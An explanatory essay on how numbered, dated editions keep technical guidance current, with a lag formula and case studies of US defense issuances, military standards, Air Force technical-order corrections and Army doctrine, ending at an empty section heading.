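# Versioned and Dated Standards as a Way to Keep Technical Guidance Current

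## How technical guidance goes out of date and what numbered editions do about it

Technical guidance is written instruction on how to build, test, repair or treat something. Examples include army repair manuals, industrial standards, rules for encrypting data and guidelines for doctors. Publishers usually issue these texts in numbered editions, date each one, and state which earlier text it replaces. US military standards work this way, and AI benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing AI models, now carry version numbers too. Publishers do this because the subject keeps changing after a text is written.

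### Why a manual goes wrong

In an invented example, a water agency issues Manual 12, *Testing Drinking Water for Lead*, to its laboratories in January 2020. The short manual names an instrument, lists the steps for using it, gives a table for converting readings into concentrations, and refers the reader to another document, Standard 40, for the sample bottles.

Over the next few years, a manufacturer releases an instrument that can detect a tenth of the concentration, so the one Manual 12 prescribes still works but is no longer a good choice. A chemist notices a misplaced decimal point that has been in the conversion table from the start. Then the body that publishes Standard 40 replaces it with Standard 41, and suppliers stop making the old bottles. Manual 12 now needs correcting in three places, although its text has not changed.

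*Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (International Risk Governance Council, 2016), a report on a conference held that year, includes an example from Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University of a requirement that outlasted its reason. Regulators required makers of cast metal parts to add extra metal because nobody could be sure how sound a casting was. Engineers now understand casting well, but the requirement is still in place. Outdated citations can also block a review. *Managing Overage Documents* (US Defense Standardization Program, 2018) reported that most of the program's overdue government documents could not pass review because they cited superseded or cancelled ones. Fixing a citation also takes more work than it seems it should. At IEEE, the engineers' professional body, a committee may revise a standard solely to update its references, but the ballot then opens the whole document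 to comment.

### Editions, changes and references

In January 2023 the agency republishes Manual 12 with the new instrument included. This is a second *edition*, a complete, identified issue of a document that replaces the one before it. The identifier can be a number, a revision letter, a version or a year. It does not matter how much has changed. Under the *new edition* entry (2013) in Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a publisher who only adds existing correction sheets to the text has produced a new edition.

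The agency fixed the decimal point in June 2020, without waiting until 2023, by sending out a single sheet headed "Manual 12, Change 1" with the correct row of the table. A *change* is a dated, limited modification to an edition that stays in force under the same identifier. Standards bodies mostly call this an amendment and distinguish it from a correction. Under the joint directives of the International Organization for Standardization and the IEC (ISO/IEC, 2026), a committee may issue a correction only for an inadvertent error or ambiguity that could lead to incorrect or unsafe use, not to update information that has become outdated since publication. The directives also allow only two amendments per document. A third requires a new edition, so that readers don't have to assemble the current text from many separate sheets.

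The cover of the 2023 edition carries the line "supersedes Manual 12, edition 1, and chapter 2 of Leaflet 3". *Supersession* is an explicit statement that one document or edition replaces all or part of another, so here the rest of Leaflet 3 remains valid. A year later the agency decides it no longer needs the leaflet and ends its validity without replacing it. This is *withdrawal*, or cancellation in military usage. Withdrawal can also come with a replacement.

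Other people's documents cite Manual 12 with or without an edition. One town's bylaw requires laboratories to follow "Manual 12, edition 1 (2020)". This is a *dated reference*, and later editions do not apply unless the town changes its bylaw. The next town's bylaw says only "Manual 12", an *undated reference*, which means the latest edition. ISO/IEC documents include a standard sentence to this effect at the head of their reference lists. The first town will go on requiring the old instrument, and possibly the misplaced decimal point, until its council changes the bylaw. The second town's legal requirement changed in January 2023 without a council vote. When European committees cite a document from outside the main standards bodies, *Normative references* (2013), from the European Committee for Standardization (CEN), prescribes a dated reference and requires the committee's secretariat to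 monitor the cited document for amendment, revision or withdrawal.

A *review cycle* is the fixed interval after which somebody must confirm, revise or withdraw a document. The agency might set five years for Manual 12. A *living document* is a text that its publisher revises continuously at one address, without successive complete editions. Manual 12 would be a living document if the agency had kept it as a web page and edited it whenever a chemist wrote in.

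### What a version number can and cannot do

The most obvious purpose of a versioning scheme is to show readers which text is in force. For example, ISO's website lists the sixth edition of the vocabulary guide behind the IEC's definitions, ISO/IEC's *General terms and their definitions concerning standardization and related activities* (1991), as "Withdrawn" and points to the 2004 text. A reader with the 1991 edition can therefore quickly find the current one.

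Numbered editions also let people cite an exact text and retrieve it later. If a laboratory reported 4 micrograms of lead per litre in 2021, anyone checking the figure needs the manual as it stood in 2021, including its conversion table. Scientists have the same problem with datasets that their owners correct and extend. *Versioning Data Is About More than Revisions* (2021) argues that researchers who fail to identify the exact version they used make their results less reproducible. Keeping old editions can make it harder to steer readers to the current text, but a publisher who deletes them to avoid confusion also deletes the evidence needed to check earlier results. Publishers usually keep the old edition available and clearly mark it as withdrawn. A living document shows readers the current text, but they can cite an exact version only if the publisher also keeps dated snapshots.

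Version numbers and dates record revisions but do not force anyone to make them, and a document that nobody revises keeps its number and looks as official as before. Review cycles only require a committee to decide whether a revision is needed. Under the ISO/IEC directives, a committee must give a first edition a "stability date" at most five years ahead and review the document before then. It may then confirm the text unchanged for up to 12 years at a time, as often as it likes. The successor to the 1991 vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Standardization and related activities* (2004), was confirmed this way in 2024 and remains current. The directives are stricter about Publicly Available Specifications, a quicker type of document for urgent market needs. These last at most six years and are then withdrawn automatically unless ISO or IEC converts them into another type of document.

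Calling guidance a "living document" does not force anyone to update it either. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses the label for its voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework*, which has a two-number versioning system for major and minor changes, regular reviews, and a review with formal outside input expected no later than 2028. Version 1.0 came out in January 2023, and NIST is still working on its successor. The online copy of *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) mentions one specific instruction to revise, which came from the White House in July 2025 rather than from the review schedule. It told NIST to remove references to misinformation; diversity, equity and inclusion; and climate change. Part of the difficulty may be that nobody decided in advance what should trigger an update. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*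 (2025) compares how prominent AI governance frameworks, including NIST's, provide for adaptation and finds that they do not specify what type of information should lead to a change.

### The arithmetic of lag

A document's lag behind its field depends on three durations. The *drafting lag*, D, is the time from the newest evidence the document covers to its publication. The *adoption lag*, A, is the time from publication to use by its intended readers. The interval between editions is T.

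Suppose that the authors of Manual 12 stopped collecting evidence in April 2019 and published in January 2020, so D is 9 months. If laboratories switch at once, A is 0. On the day they open the manual, its newest evidence is already 9 months old, and it ages by a month every month until the next edition replaces it in January 2023. With T at 36 months, the evidence is then 45 months old. In general the age of the evidence behind the text in use runs from D + A up to D + A + T, then drops back to D + A and starts climbing again. On a graph this is a sawtooth, and since each tooth rises in a straight line the average height is halfway up:

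mean age = D + A + T/2

For Manual 12 that gives 9 + 0 + 18 = 27 months. Engineers use the same calculation to find how stale a networked sensor's latest reading is. *Age of Information* (Yates, Sun and colleagues, 2020) derives a general formula that reduces to this one when the delay and the interval are constant.

Whether 27 months matters depends on how fast the subject changes. As an illustration, suppose the manual relies on a quantity that doubles every 6 months, such as the number of samples an instrument can process for a given price. Over 27 months it doubles four and a half times, growing about 23-fold. If the agency could cut D to 1 month and T to 3, the mean age would be 2.5 months and the quantity would grow by a factor of about 1.3 in that time. The table shows some cases in between.

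| D (months) | A (months) | T (months) | Age of evidence, lowest to highest | Mean age | Growth over the mean age |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 36 | 9 to 45 | 27 | 23-fold |
| 9 | 12 | 36 | 21 to 57 | 39 | 91-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 36 | 1 to 37 | 19 | 9-fold |
| 9 | 0 | 3 | 9 to 12 | 10.5 | 3.4-fold |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 1.3-fold |

Publishing every quarter while drafting still takes nine months leaves the text 3.4-fold behind, because publishing more often does not shorten D or A. Part of D is procedural. Under the ISO/IEC directives, a final draft can wait up to 12 weeks for distribution, then goes to a six-week vote during which no technical change is possible, then has up to six weeks to reach publication. New evidence can therefore be kept out for up to 24 weeks.

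The formula can understate the age of the guidance people use. D is measured from the newest evidence in the document, and most of the evidence will be older. A differs from reader to reader, and some readers never switch. Irregular schedules also lead to a higher mean age than regular ones with the same average interval, because readers spend most of their time inside the long gaps. If the agency alternated intervals of 12 and 60 months, the mean interval would still be 36 months, but the general formula of Yates and colleagues gives a mean age of 35 months instead of 27.

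Calculating growth from the manual's average age also understates the average gap between the manual and the field. In the first row of the table, the field is 2.8-fold ahead of the manual when the edition appears and 181-fold ahead when the next edition replaces it three years later. The average gap over those three years is about 43-fold.

On a busy network, sending updates as quickly as possible can also make the receiver's information older, because the updates queue behind one another. A drafting office that starts more editions than its approvers can clear would have the same problem, with T nominally falling while D grows.

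### Principles age more slowly than tools

This matters little when the subject changes slowly. If the quantity in the example doubled every ten years, it would grow by about 17 percent in 27 months, and few readers would notice. The same manual can contain both slow-changing and fast-changing guidance. "Use an instrument that can detect lead well below the harmful level" will probably hold for decades, while the instrument's model number may be out of date in three years. The ISO/IEC vocabulary could go twenty years unchanged because it defines words such as "standard" and "revision".

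Guidance may stay current longer if it is written as principles wherever possible. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a similar case for law, arguing that a general, well-tested body of law rarely needs to respond to new technology at all, and that premature regulation may lock in early designs. But a laboratory technician buying an instrument needs to know which ones satisfy the principle, and if the agency doesn't work that out, each laboratory will have to do so separately, perhaps badly. Precise rules settle the question, but they need more upkeep and are hardest to write in the fields where they go out of date soonest. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), on the regulation of the most capable AI models, notes that rules for emerging technologies need more frequent updating, which can be difficult, and that rules are hard to draft without knowing what adequate behaviour would be.

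A publisher can compromise by keeping the principles in the main text and moving the details that go out of date quickly into an annex with its own number and a much shorter revision interval. The ISO/IEC directives allow something similar. A committee that expects a document to need frequent modification can ask for a dedicated maintenance agency or keep the standard as a database.

### Planned adaptation

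Scholars of regulation have studied how to force updates under the name *planned adaptation*, meaning rules written with their own revision built in. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, reserve the term for cases with both a prior commitment to re-evaluate a policy from scratch and a systematic effort to gather new facts for that re-evaluation. They collected 32 US federal initiatives meant to revisit existing rules, mostly on the environment, health and safety, and found that five met the definition: air quality standards, aviation safety, drug safety after approval, and nutrition requirements for humans and for animals. They excluded over half because they could not establish that the initiative had ever operated or had affected the substance of a rule. Six of these were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, and they could not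 confirm that agencies had carried out any of them. Other initiatives changed rules without new evidence, or gathered evidence and left the rules alone, as the highway safety agency did with its studies of past rules. The search was informal, and some unconfirmed reviews may have taken place. But the 32 were already the promising candidates, so five in 32 may overstate how common planned adaptation is.

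Even the review programs that survived ran late. Congress ordered the Environmental Protection Agency to review its air quality standards every five years, but the agency missed the schedule and began several reviews only after lawsuits and court orders. The reviews still changed policy. As studies tied smaller particles to illness, the standard for airborne particles moved from total soot and dust to particles under 10 micrometres, and later to those under 2.5. A scientific panel had updated the recommended daily intake of nutrients about every five years until its core funding ended in 1995, after which reviews depended on finding sponsors case by case.

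In the cases where McCray and colleagues traced the origin of the arrangement, it came from outside the agency that had to carry it out, usually from Congress. Agencies had reasons to resist. Officials told McCray and colleagues that their budgets barely covered writing new rules, and it is awkward to enforce a rule that may soon be relaxed or dropped. According to IRGC's record of the 2016 conference, Oye added that established firms like predictable rules and suspect that revisions will only make them stricter. Much of this resistance should be weaker for a voluntary manual than for a binding regulation, since nobody has to enforce the manual, but the budget problem applies to both.

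## US defense instructions and military standards

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since 2025, runs two versioning schemes. One covers its internal policy documents, which bind the armed services and defense agencies on matters from pest control to nuclear weapons safety. The other covers military standards, which officials cite in contracts so that suppliers build and test equipment the same way. Both schemes have numbered editions, dated changes, statements of what each document replaces, and a review cycle, but many documents in both go past their review dates.

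### Numbers, dates and changes

Instruction 5025.01 sets the rules for the department's policy documents, which it calls issuances. The current edition, the Department of War's *DoW Issuances Program* (2026), took effect on January 20, 2026, and "reissues and cancels" the edition of August 2016. There are five types of issuance. A directive assigns authority and is normally no more than 12 pages long. An instruction sets policy for one area of work, and a manual gives detailed procedures for carrying out that policy. Administrative instructions cover the headquarters offices. The department issues a directive-type memorandum in place of a directive, instruction or manual when there is no time to write or change one in the usual way.

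A reissued document keeps its number, according to the Department of War's *Processing DoW Issuances* (2025), a handbook for the staff who draft these texts. The number 5025.01 has therefore referred to editions from 2007, 2012, 2014, 2016 and 2026, and only the date tells them apart. A citation that gives only the number is an undated reference, and a new edition can make it wrong. The handbook's November 2025 version refers readers to Table 1 of Instruction 5025.01 for the official timelines, but the edition issued two months later moved the timelines to Table 3 and put a list of document types in Table 1.

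An office can amend less than a quarter of a document by issuing a change, but should reissue the whole text if more needs amending. The changed document keeps its original date, and the Directives Division, which runs the programme, adds the number and date of the change underneath. An *administrative change* updates things like job titles, web addresses and the dates of references, or copies in wording that the secretary has already ordered. For an instruction or manual, it needs no legal review or agreement from other offices. A *substantive change* adds new information or amends an essential section that may be wrong, misleading or unnecessary. It normally goes through the full approval process.

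Reviewers of a change comment only on the changed text, unless they find a serious problem elsewhere, such as a conflict with the law. This rule keeps small changes from growing, unlike IEEE's ballots on updated references.

Readers need to check both the date of a directive and the date of any change to it. In August 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Directives*, dated the directive on civilian personnel management November 25, 1996, and its Change 1 March 3, 2026. Neither date shows whether the change affected the policy or only names and titles.

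The responsible office can cancel a document by naming it on the cover of a new or reissued one. The handbook calls this method ideal because it is simple, but it works only when a related document is already being issued or reissued. Otherwise the office starts a separate cancellation, which other offices and the lawyers review. The Directives Division then takes the document off the active list and adds it to a searchable database of cancelled ones.

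### Five stages and 160 workdays

A new or reissued document passes through five stages. During *development*, the responsible office drafts the text and gets agreement within its own organisation. During *precoordination*, the Directives Division checks the draft against its standards, and the office may ask the department's lawyers for an early review. During *formal coordination*, the draft goes to every part of the department with a stake in it. *Presignature* consists of another check by the Directives Division, a compulsory legal review and, if the text will be public, a security clearance. Finally, a senior official approves the document and the Directives Division publishes it on its website; documents that aren't on the website have no authority.

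The Department of War sets a time limit in workdays for every step except drafting. Added up by stage, the limits are:

| Stage | New or reissued document | Substantive change | Directive-type memorandum | Cancellation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | not timed | not timed | not timed | not timed |
| Precoordination | 30 | 18 | 18 | 11 |
| Formal coordination | 42 | 27 | 27 | 14 |
| Presignature | 69 | 39 | 39 | 19 |
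| Approval and publication | 19 | 14 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 160 | 98 | 91 | 51 |
| Total with optional legal review | 192 | 120 | – | – |

After the office finishes writing, the 160 workdays take 32 weeks, or a little over seven months. The optional legal review extends this to almost nine months, and even a cancellation can take ten weeks.

These limits are much longer than the previous ones. The Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Program* (2016) allowed 126 workdays for a new document of under 35 pages. Drafting and internal agreement took up 40 of those, leaving 86 for the stages that are now allowed 160. The department's *List of Changes to DoD Instruction 5025.01* had presented the 2016 timeline as accelerated and as tracking documents from the drafting stage. Ten years later the department dropped both the shorter limits and the time limit on drafting, although the Directives Division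 still asks for progress updates on drafts that carry out new laws or orders from the president or secretary. The new limits may only be more realistic, since a deadline that offices routinely miss is a poor guide to how long the work takes.

An office that uses all the time allowed has a drafting lag, D, of at least seven months, but this accounts for little of a document's age. If the office reissues a document every ten years (T) without changes in between, the formula D + A + T/2 gives a mean age of about 67 months, even with an adoption lag, A, of zero. Halving the official timeline would reduce that by less than four months, while halving the interval to five years would reduce it by 30. The timeline also affects the interval, because an office that expects to spend most of a year getting agreement will be less keen to start a revision.

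### Why so many offices have to agree

An instruction from one office can order the Army, the Navy and a dozen agencies to do work they had no part in planning, so the Defense Department lets them object before it is issued. An objection, called a "nonconcur", normally has to rest on serious grounds, such as a conflict with the law or existing policy, an unnecessary risk to life, or an unreasonable burden on the objector's resources. The drafting office must try to settle it, if necessary by passing it up to more senior officials, but can go ahead without agreement if it explains both sides to the official who approves the document. If an office misses the deadline to respond, the drafter records "No Response" and may carry on.

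The lawyers check that the text is consistent with the law and look for legal risks. Two officials must also have the chance to comment on every document. One is the Inspector General, whose office checks that the text deals with the findings of earlier audits and investigations. Under the Department of Defense's 2016 edition, cancellations also needed a legal review, in case an office cancelled something that a statute or presidential order still required. This is a risk for a department that has to obey its own documents, but not for a publisher of voluntary guidance.

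The Department of War warns that documents that overrun the approval timeline risk becoming obsolete. It treats other offices' agreement as out of date one year after the deadline for comments, compared with three months in the 2016 edition. The Directives Division can also require fresh agreement when a new president takes office. Adding new material late in the process is hard because the division can refuse to publish a document that the drafters changed in substance after the legal review. For a new or reissued document, the official timeline allows up to 31 workdays between the end of that review and publication.

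### An expiry date that disappeared

The Department of Defense has at times tried to force revisions with hard deadlines. Its *DoD Directives Program* (2007) required offices to review directives before their fourth anniversary and then reissue, cancel or certify them as current. A certified directive still had to be reissued or cancelled within six years. A 2010 amendment extended these limits to five and seven years and applied them to instructions and manuals as well.

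The Department of Defense's *DoD Directives Program* (2012) kept both limits and added an expiry date. On the deputy secretary's orders, new and reissued documents would expire ten years after publication and be removed from the website unless a senior official granted an extension. The department changed its templates to match, and its *General changes to all standards* required each new document to include a clause with its expiry date, which the Directives Division filled in when it posted the text. Instruction 5025.01 was itself set to expire on September 26, 2022.

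In June 2014 the next edition, the Department of Defense's *DoD Issuances Program* (2014), replaced the five-year certification with an annual review but kept the expiry date. Four months later, Change 1 ended automatic expiry at ten years, and the Directives Division would instead "process" documents for cancellation at that age. By 2016 the paragraph on expiry stated only that the division "may" do so, although a table in the same edition still had "will". Documents published after the 2012 order could not have turned ten before 2022, so automatic expiry ended before it could remove any of them.

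| Edition | Ordinary documents | Directive-type memorandums |
|---|---|---|
| 2007, as amended in 2010 | Review by year 5; if certified as current, reissue or cancel by year 7 | 180 days |
| 2012 | The same, and expiry at year 10 | 6 months |
| June 2014 | Annual review; expiry at year 10 | 12 months |
| October 2014 | Annual review; processed for cancellation at year 10 | 12 months |
| 2016 | Annual review; may be processed for cancellation at year 10 | 12 months |
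| 2026 | Annual review; "should" be updated or cancelled within 10 years | 2 years |

A lapsed order can leave people without the authority to do their jobs, which is a good reason not to let binding documents expire by default. The ten-year deadline also gave offices a reason to leave errors in older documents. In the 2014 edition, it applied to documents "published or changed" after March 25, 2012, and counted from the original publication date. Older documents that had not been changed since then only "should" be updated within ten years. An office that corrected a 2006 document in 2013 would therefore have set it to expire in 2016, while one that left the errors alone faced no hard deadline.

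The Department of War now sets expiry dates only for directive-type memorandums. Offices must still review each of their documents every year to check that the policy matches current law and that the references, responsibilities and organisation names are correct. The 2026 edition is inconsistent about what happens to old documents. Under its table of document types, the Directives Division will evaluate documents over ten years old and may propose removing them, but its paragraph on expiry sets the threshold at 20 years and lets the division recommend removal if the outdated policy is harmful.

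In July 2026 the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, had about 175 dated manuals and volumes. Around 60 were more than ten years old, but only seven were over 20. Those seven included a 1995 manual on running schools for the children of service members and the oldest item on the list, a 1985 regulation on recreation programmes for civilian employees. In August 2026 the list of directives still included two from 1982 and one from 1987 on equal employment opportunity, last changed in 1992. The directive on support for commercial space launches dates from 1986, 16 years before SpaceX was founded, and has been changed only once, in 1988.

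An old document can still be correct. Many of the 60 older manuals have had recent changes, and a short directive that delegates authority can stay correct for decades. But readers can't tell from the lists whether a document passed its annual review or was never reviewed, because the department doesn't publish review dates. ISO's five-year reviews work differently, but ISO does record when a committee last confirmed a standard.

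### Temporary memorandums that stay

Directive-type memorandums have an expiry date. An office may issue one only for something time-sensitive, such as a new law, a presidential order or imminent danger to life, and may not use it to change policy permanently. Before the memorandum expires, the office must cancel it or move its content into a permanent document.

The early time limits were hard to meet. In 2012 a memorandum lasted six months, or roughly 125 workdays, while the Department of Defense allowed up to 179 workdays to get a new instruction to signature, not counting drafting. An office could therefore run out of time even if it had finished the draft when it issued the memorandum. Amending an existing document was feasible because it took 97 workdays. The department has since extended the limit to 12 months and then to two years, which fits the process better but leaves temporary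 rules in force for longer.

Extensions can keep a memorandum in force even longer. DTM 17-004, on civilian employees who deploy overseas, was issued in January 2017, when the limit was 12 months, and received its ninth change in February 2026. Extensions are easier to grant than to refuse, because the chief of the Directives Division can grant one, but a recommendation to refuse must go to a more senior official. But an office requesting an extra year must submit a plan to move the memorandum into a permanent document within that year.

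The memorandums are not especially fast either. They take 91 workdays, only seven fewer than a substantive change to an existing document, although an office can negotiate a quicker timeline for a high priority. In urgent cases, the secretary or deputy secretary can sign a policy memorandum that bypasses the process. The 2016 edition required offices to turn these policy memorandums into ordinary documents within 12 months unless told otherwise, but the Department of War has dropped that deadline. Technical manuals for equipment have a separate, much quicker process for urgent corrections.

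### Military standards: letters, changes and notices

Military standards follow different rules. The main ones are in DoDM 4120.24, the manual of the Defense Standardization Program, and in MIL-STD-962, which prescribes the format of the standards. A letter after the number identifies each edition, which is called a *revision*. MIL-STD-810G, a standard for testing whether equipment survives conditions such as heat, shock and dust, came out in 2008, and MIL-STD-810H replaced it in 2019. Readers can therefore tell the two editions apart by their identifiers, which isn't possible with Instruction 5025.01.

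A military standard keeps its revision letter when it is changed. The responsible office reissues the full text with the change included, so readers don't have to combine the original with loose sheets. For example, the system safety standard MIL-STD-882E, published in 2012, became "MIL-STD-882E with Change 1" in 2023. After five changes, the office must issue a new revision. This rule limits the number of changes, as ISO and IEC do by allowing at most two amendments, whereas the rule for policy documents limits how much of the text a change may alter.

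The office uses *notices* to publish other decisions, which affect a standard's status but not its text. A *validation notice* records that the office has reviewed the standard and found it still fit for use, which restarts the five-year review period. A standard that becomes *inactive for new design* remains valid for buying replacement parts, but engineers may not use it in new equipment. This status is useful to an organisation that flies aircraft for 50 years, because it needs the old specification for spares long after it stops wanting it in new designs.

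A *cancellation notice* ends the standard's validity. If another document replaces it directly, the notice names that document as the superseding one, and buyers can use it instead. In other cases, the notice only lists documents that users might consult. An engineer then has to check whether a listed document covers the same requirements, because a buyer who substituted it automatically could end up with parts that don't fit.

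All notices to a standard share one numbered series. Suppose an office reviews MIL-STD-123, finds it sound and issues Notice 1 to validate it. Years later, the office decides nobody needs the standard and cancels it with Notice 2. A repair depot then points out that it still relies on the standard, so the office reinstates it with Notice 3. The text has not changed, but a reader who had seen only Notice 2 would wrongly think the standard was still cancelled.

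The contract determines which edition a supplier must follow. Military standards include a stock clause under which, unless otherwise specified, the applicable issues of the documents they cite are those named in the solicitation or contract. A company whose contract cites revision G can keep working to it after revision H appears, until someone amends the contract. This protects suppliers from changes to their obligations partway through a job, but when equipment stays in production for decades, a new revision can take far longer to adopt than to draft.

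### The 1994 reform and what it left behind

By the early 1990s the Pentagon had tens of thousands of specifications and standards, and critics argued that many of them locked suppliers into old methods and kept commercial companies from bidding. In June 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry ordered buyers to describe the performance they needed or cite commercial standards, and to get a waiver before requiring most military ones. Over the next few years the department cancelled thousands of documents, converted others into performance specifications and handed many subjects over to industry bodies.

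The reform cleared out more old text than any review cycle, and it took an order from the defense secretary, much as Congress imposed most of the successful review programmes that McCray and colleagues studied. But industry bodies could take over a subject only if their members wanted to maintain a standard on it. In 1998 the department cancelled MIL-STD-1629A, its 1980 procedure for working out how a system can fail and how serious each failure would be, without a direct replacement. Engineers in military and space programmes still use it. In 2005 the Pentagon dropped the waiver requirement, so buyers could again cite military standards without special permission.

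Cancelling a standard also leaves an outdated reference in every document that cites it. In 2018 the standardization programme found that most of its overdue documents were stuck on superseded or cancelled references. One would expect this after a mass cancellation, although later cancellations probably contributed too. DoDM 4120.24, the manual with the rules for overdue standards, dates from September 24, 2014, and was last changed in 2018. By July 2026 it was almost two years past the ten-year mark.

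## Military technical manuals in the field

The US Air Force has a system for correcting its *technical orders*, the manuals that its members must follow when they operate, inspect or repair equipment. With deadlines as short as 48 hours, the system means that a mechanic who finds a dangerous mistake doesn't have to wait years for the next edition. The US Army updates its doctrine, the manuals on how to fight, much more slowly. When Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the Army's guidance on stopping small drones was nearly five years old.

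### How the Air Force grades an error report

The U.S. Air Force's *AF Technical Order System* (2024), itself a technical order (TO 00-5-1), contains the rules for reporting faults in manuals. Any user can report a fault by filing a *recommended change* through the online catalogue or from the device that holds the manuals, and the user picks a grade for the report. A supervisor reviews the report, and a product improvement manager in the user's organisation checks the grade and forwards the report to the specialist responsible for the manual. The deadlines run from when the product improvement manager receives the report.

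| Grade | When it applies | Decision due | Correction due, if approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | The fault would kill or seriously injure someone, cause extensive damage or stop essential work | 48 hours, or 72 for a work stoppage | Same deadline |
| Urgent | The fault could cause injury or damage or endanger a mission, or fixing it could save over $25,000 or 1,000 working hours a year | 15 days | 40 days |
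| Routine | Everything else | 45 days | 365 days |

The Air Force grades a report of a safety fault in a manual as an emergency if the fault WOULD cause harm and as urgent if it COULD (the capitals are the Air Force's). Under the savings rule, a report proposing a cheaper way to do a job can also be graded urgent. The grades help only if most reports fall below these two, so reviewers can downgrade a report, but they have to justify it.

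The specialist must answer an emergency report within 48 hours, but can reject or downgrade it instead of correcting the manual. With a routine report, the specialist can defer the correction, wait for an engineering study, or set the report aside if the equipment is obsolete. The specialist must review these unresolved reports every 90 days, in case an accident or a build-up of similar reports justifies a higher grade.

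Even if a report of an error in a manual is approved, mechanics can't act on it until the Air Force publishes the correction. If the error affects an essential step, the work may have to stop, so units have a strong reason to report errors and follow up on their reports.

### One correction from report to cancellation

In an invented example, a technician is using the manual for an aircraft jack. If she follows the steps in order, she will release the pressure before fitting the locking pin, which would drop the aircraft on anyone underneath. She files an emergency report, and the product improvement manager receives it at 9 a.m. on Monday, June 1, 2026.

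The specialist has until 9 a.m. on Wednesday to respond, and agrees that the steps are in the wrong order. Because the Air Force distributes this manual both on paper and as a PDF, the specialist can issue an *interim safety supplement*, a short document that identifies the page and paragraph and gives the correct steps but doesn't replace the page. The online system notifies the offices that distribute manuals at each base, and those offices must acknowledge an emergency notice within two hours.

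A librarian then files the supplement in front of the manual's title page, circles the affected paragraph number in pencil and writes the supplement's number beside it. Librarians normally have five working days to do this, or 36 hours for copies stored away from the main library. The specialist's office merges the supplement into the electronic manual. Portable devices receive the new file when they next synchronise, which they must do at least every seven days.

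The supplement is temporary, and the Air Force must move its correction into the manual through a change or a new edition within 40 days of publishing it, by July 13. The title page of the change lists the supplement as superseded, so the librarian replaces the old page with the new one and throws the supplement away. The supplement's catalogue entry is removed 120 days later, on November 10. The Air Force can't reinstate a rescinded supplement and must issue a new one if it needs the content again.

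Correcting a manual after a report is allowed to take at most 42 days, less than the Department of War allows just to cancel a policy document. The emergency grade cuts the drafting lag to two days, and most of the remaining delay is adoption lag, which can be up to a week for a device that has just synchronised. These are official limits, and given the Pentagon's record with its own review dates, some offices may not meet them.

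### Army doctrine and the wiki trial

Anyone can check whether a locking pin goes in before or after the pressure is released. Errors in doctrine are harder to settle, because officers can disagree for years about how a platoon should defend a village. According to the U.S. Army's *Army announces test of wikis to revise TTPs* (2009), the Army needed three to five years to agree on a field manual and update it.

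That announcement, on June 30, 2009, introduced an experiment in which the Army put seven manuals on an internal wiki and let soldiers edit them. The manuals included the interim manual on drone operations and the manual for rifle platoons in units with Stryker armoured vehicles, according to Small Wars Journal's *Want to Change Army Doctrine?* (2009). Anyone with an account on the Army's internal network could take part. The trial would last 90 days, after which the Army would assess it and start converting more than 200 manuals, according to the U.S. Army's *Combined Arms Center tests wikis to update tactics, techniques and procedures*. The White House's *Wikified Army Field Guide* described the wiki as a way to add knowledge from the field that a small group of official authors often missed.

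Unlike Wikipedia, the wiki required editors to have a military email address, which made them identifiable, and let the branch responsible for each manual decide which edits to keep, according to StrategyPage's *Support* (2009). Vandalism was therefore unlikely, but the same people still had to approve every change. The wiki could collect suggestions faster, but if it worked well, it would also have given the approvers more to read.

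The Army doesn't appear to have published a count of the edits, an assessment of the wiki trial or a reason for ending it, so it is hard to tell whether soldiers had little to add or the branches couldn't keep up. The wiki didn't replace numbered editions. In February 2011, the Army announced updates to its most important field manuals, including a Change 1 to FM 3-0, its main operations manual (U.S. Army, 2011). Under a reorganisation of doctrine that began that year, it planned to use the wiki for comments on draft techniques manuals while the official text stayed fixed.

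The Army also had an older method for urgent doctrine, the interim field manual, which carried an expiry date. Its interim manual on counterinsurgency, dated October 1, 2004, was due to expire two years later, during the Iraq war. The full replacement, FM 3-24, didn't come out until December 2006. Interim manuals sometimes outlasted their expiry dates, and in February 2011 the Army was still issuing a change to one from January 2008.

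### Counter-drone doctrine and the war in Ukraine

The Army's manual on defending against drones is ATP 3-01.81, an "Army techniques publication", which ranks below a field manual. The first edition, published on April 13, 2017, described drones as having "proliferated exponentially over the past decade" (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2017). It dealt mainly with low, slow and small aircraft, and with how units of brigade size and below should plan and train against them, according to DSIAC's *Army Releases Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (c-UAS) Training Document* (2017).

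The U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023) superseded the manual's first edition on August 11, 2023, 76 months after that edition came out. For the last 17 of those months, Ukraine and Russia were fighting a full-scale war in which both sides used small drones to find targets and drop explosives.

The war then changed faster than the Army updated the manual. Ukraine's defence ministry said that in 2024 it had bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer through a video link, and that it planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025. If purchases kept tripling every year, they would grow almost sevenfold in 21 months, the time the Army took to publish its third edition. Purchases are a crude measure of how quickly the manual went out of date, because techniques don't become outdated in proportion to the number of drones.

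The technology changed too. The 2023 edition tells soldiers to attack a drone's communication links and explains that the control signal can reveal the operator's location. In 2024 Russian and Ukrainian units began flying drones that trail a long optical fibre, leaving no radio link to jam or trace. An appendix with four examples of counter-drone equipment, including the Drone Buster and the Smart Shooter, was also likely to date quickly. Other parts have held up better, including the advice to assume that an enemy drone is always watching and to combine several layers of defence.

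The 2023 edition told soldiers that countering a drone was not very different from countering a helicopter or another aircraft. Principles usually outlast tools, but this one aged almost as badly as the edition's details because it rested on an assumption about how many drones a unit would face. By October 2026 the Army had published *How The Army Fights*, a 46-page guide for larger formations. According to Military Times' *Disrupt, Strike, Assault and Endure* (2026), the guide accepts that drones which seem to see everything have made an infantry advance harder than ever. The guide also says that years of counterinsurgency produced units that rarely had to move under a contested sky.

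### Publishing faster in 2025 and 2026

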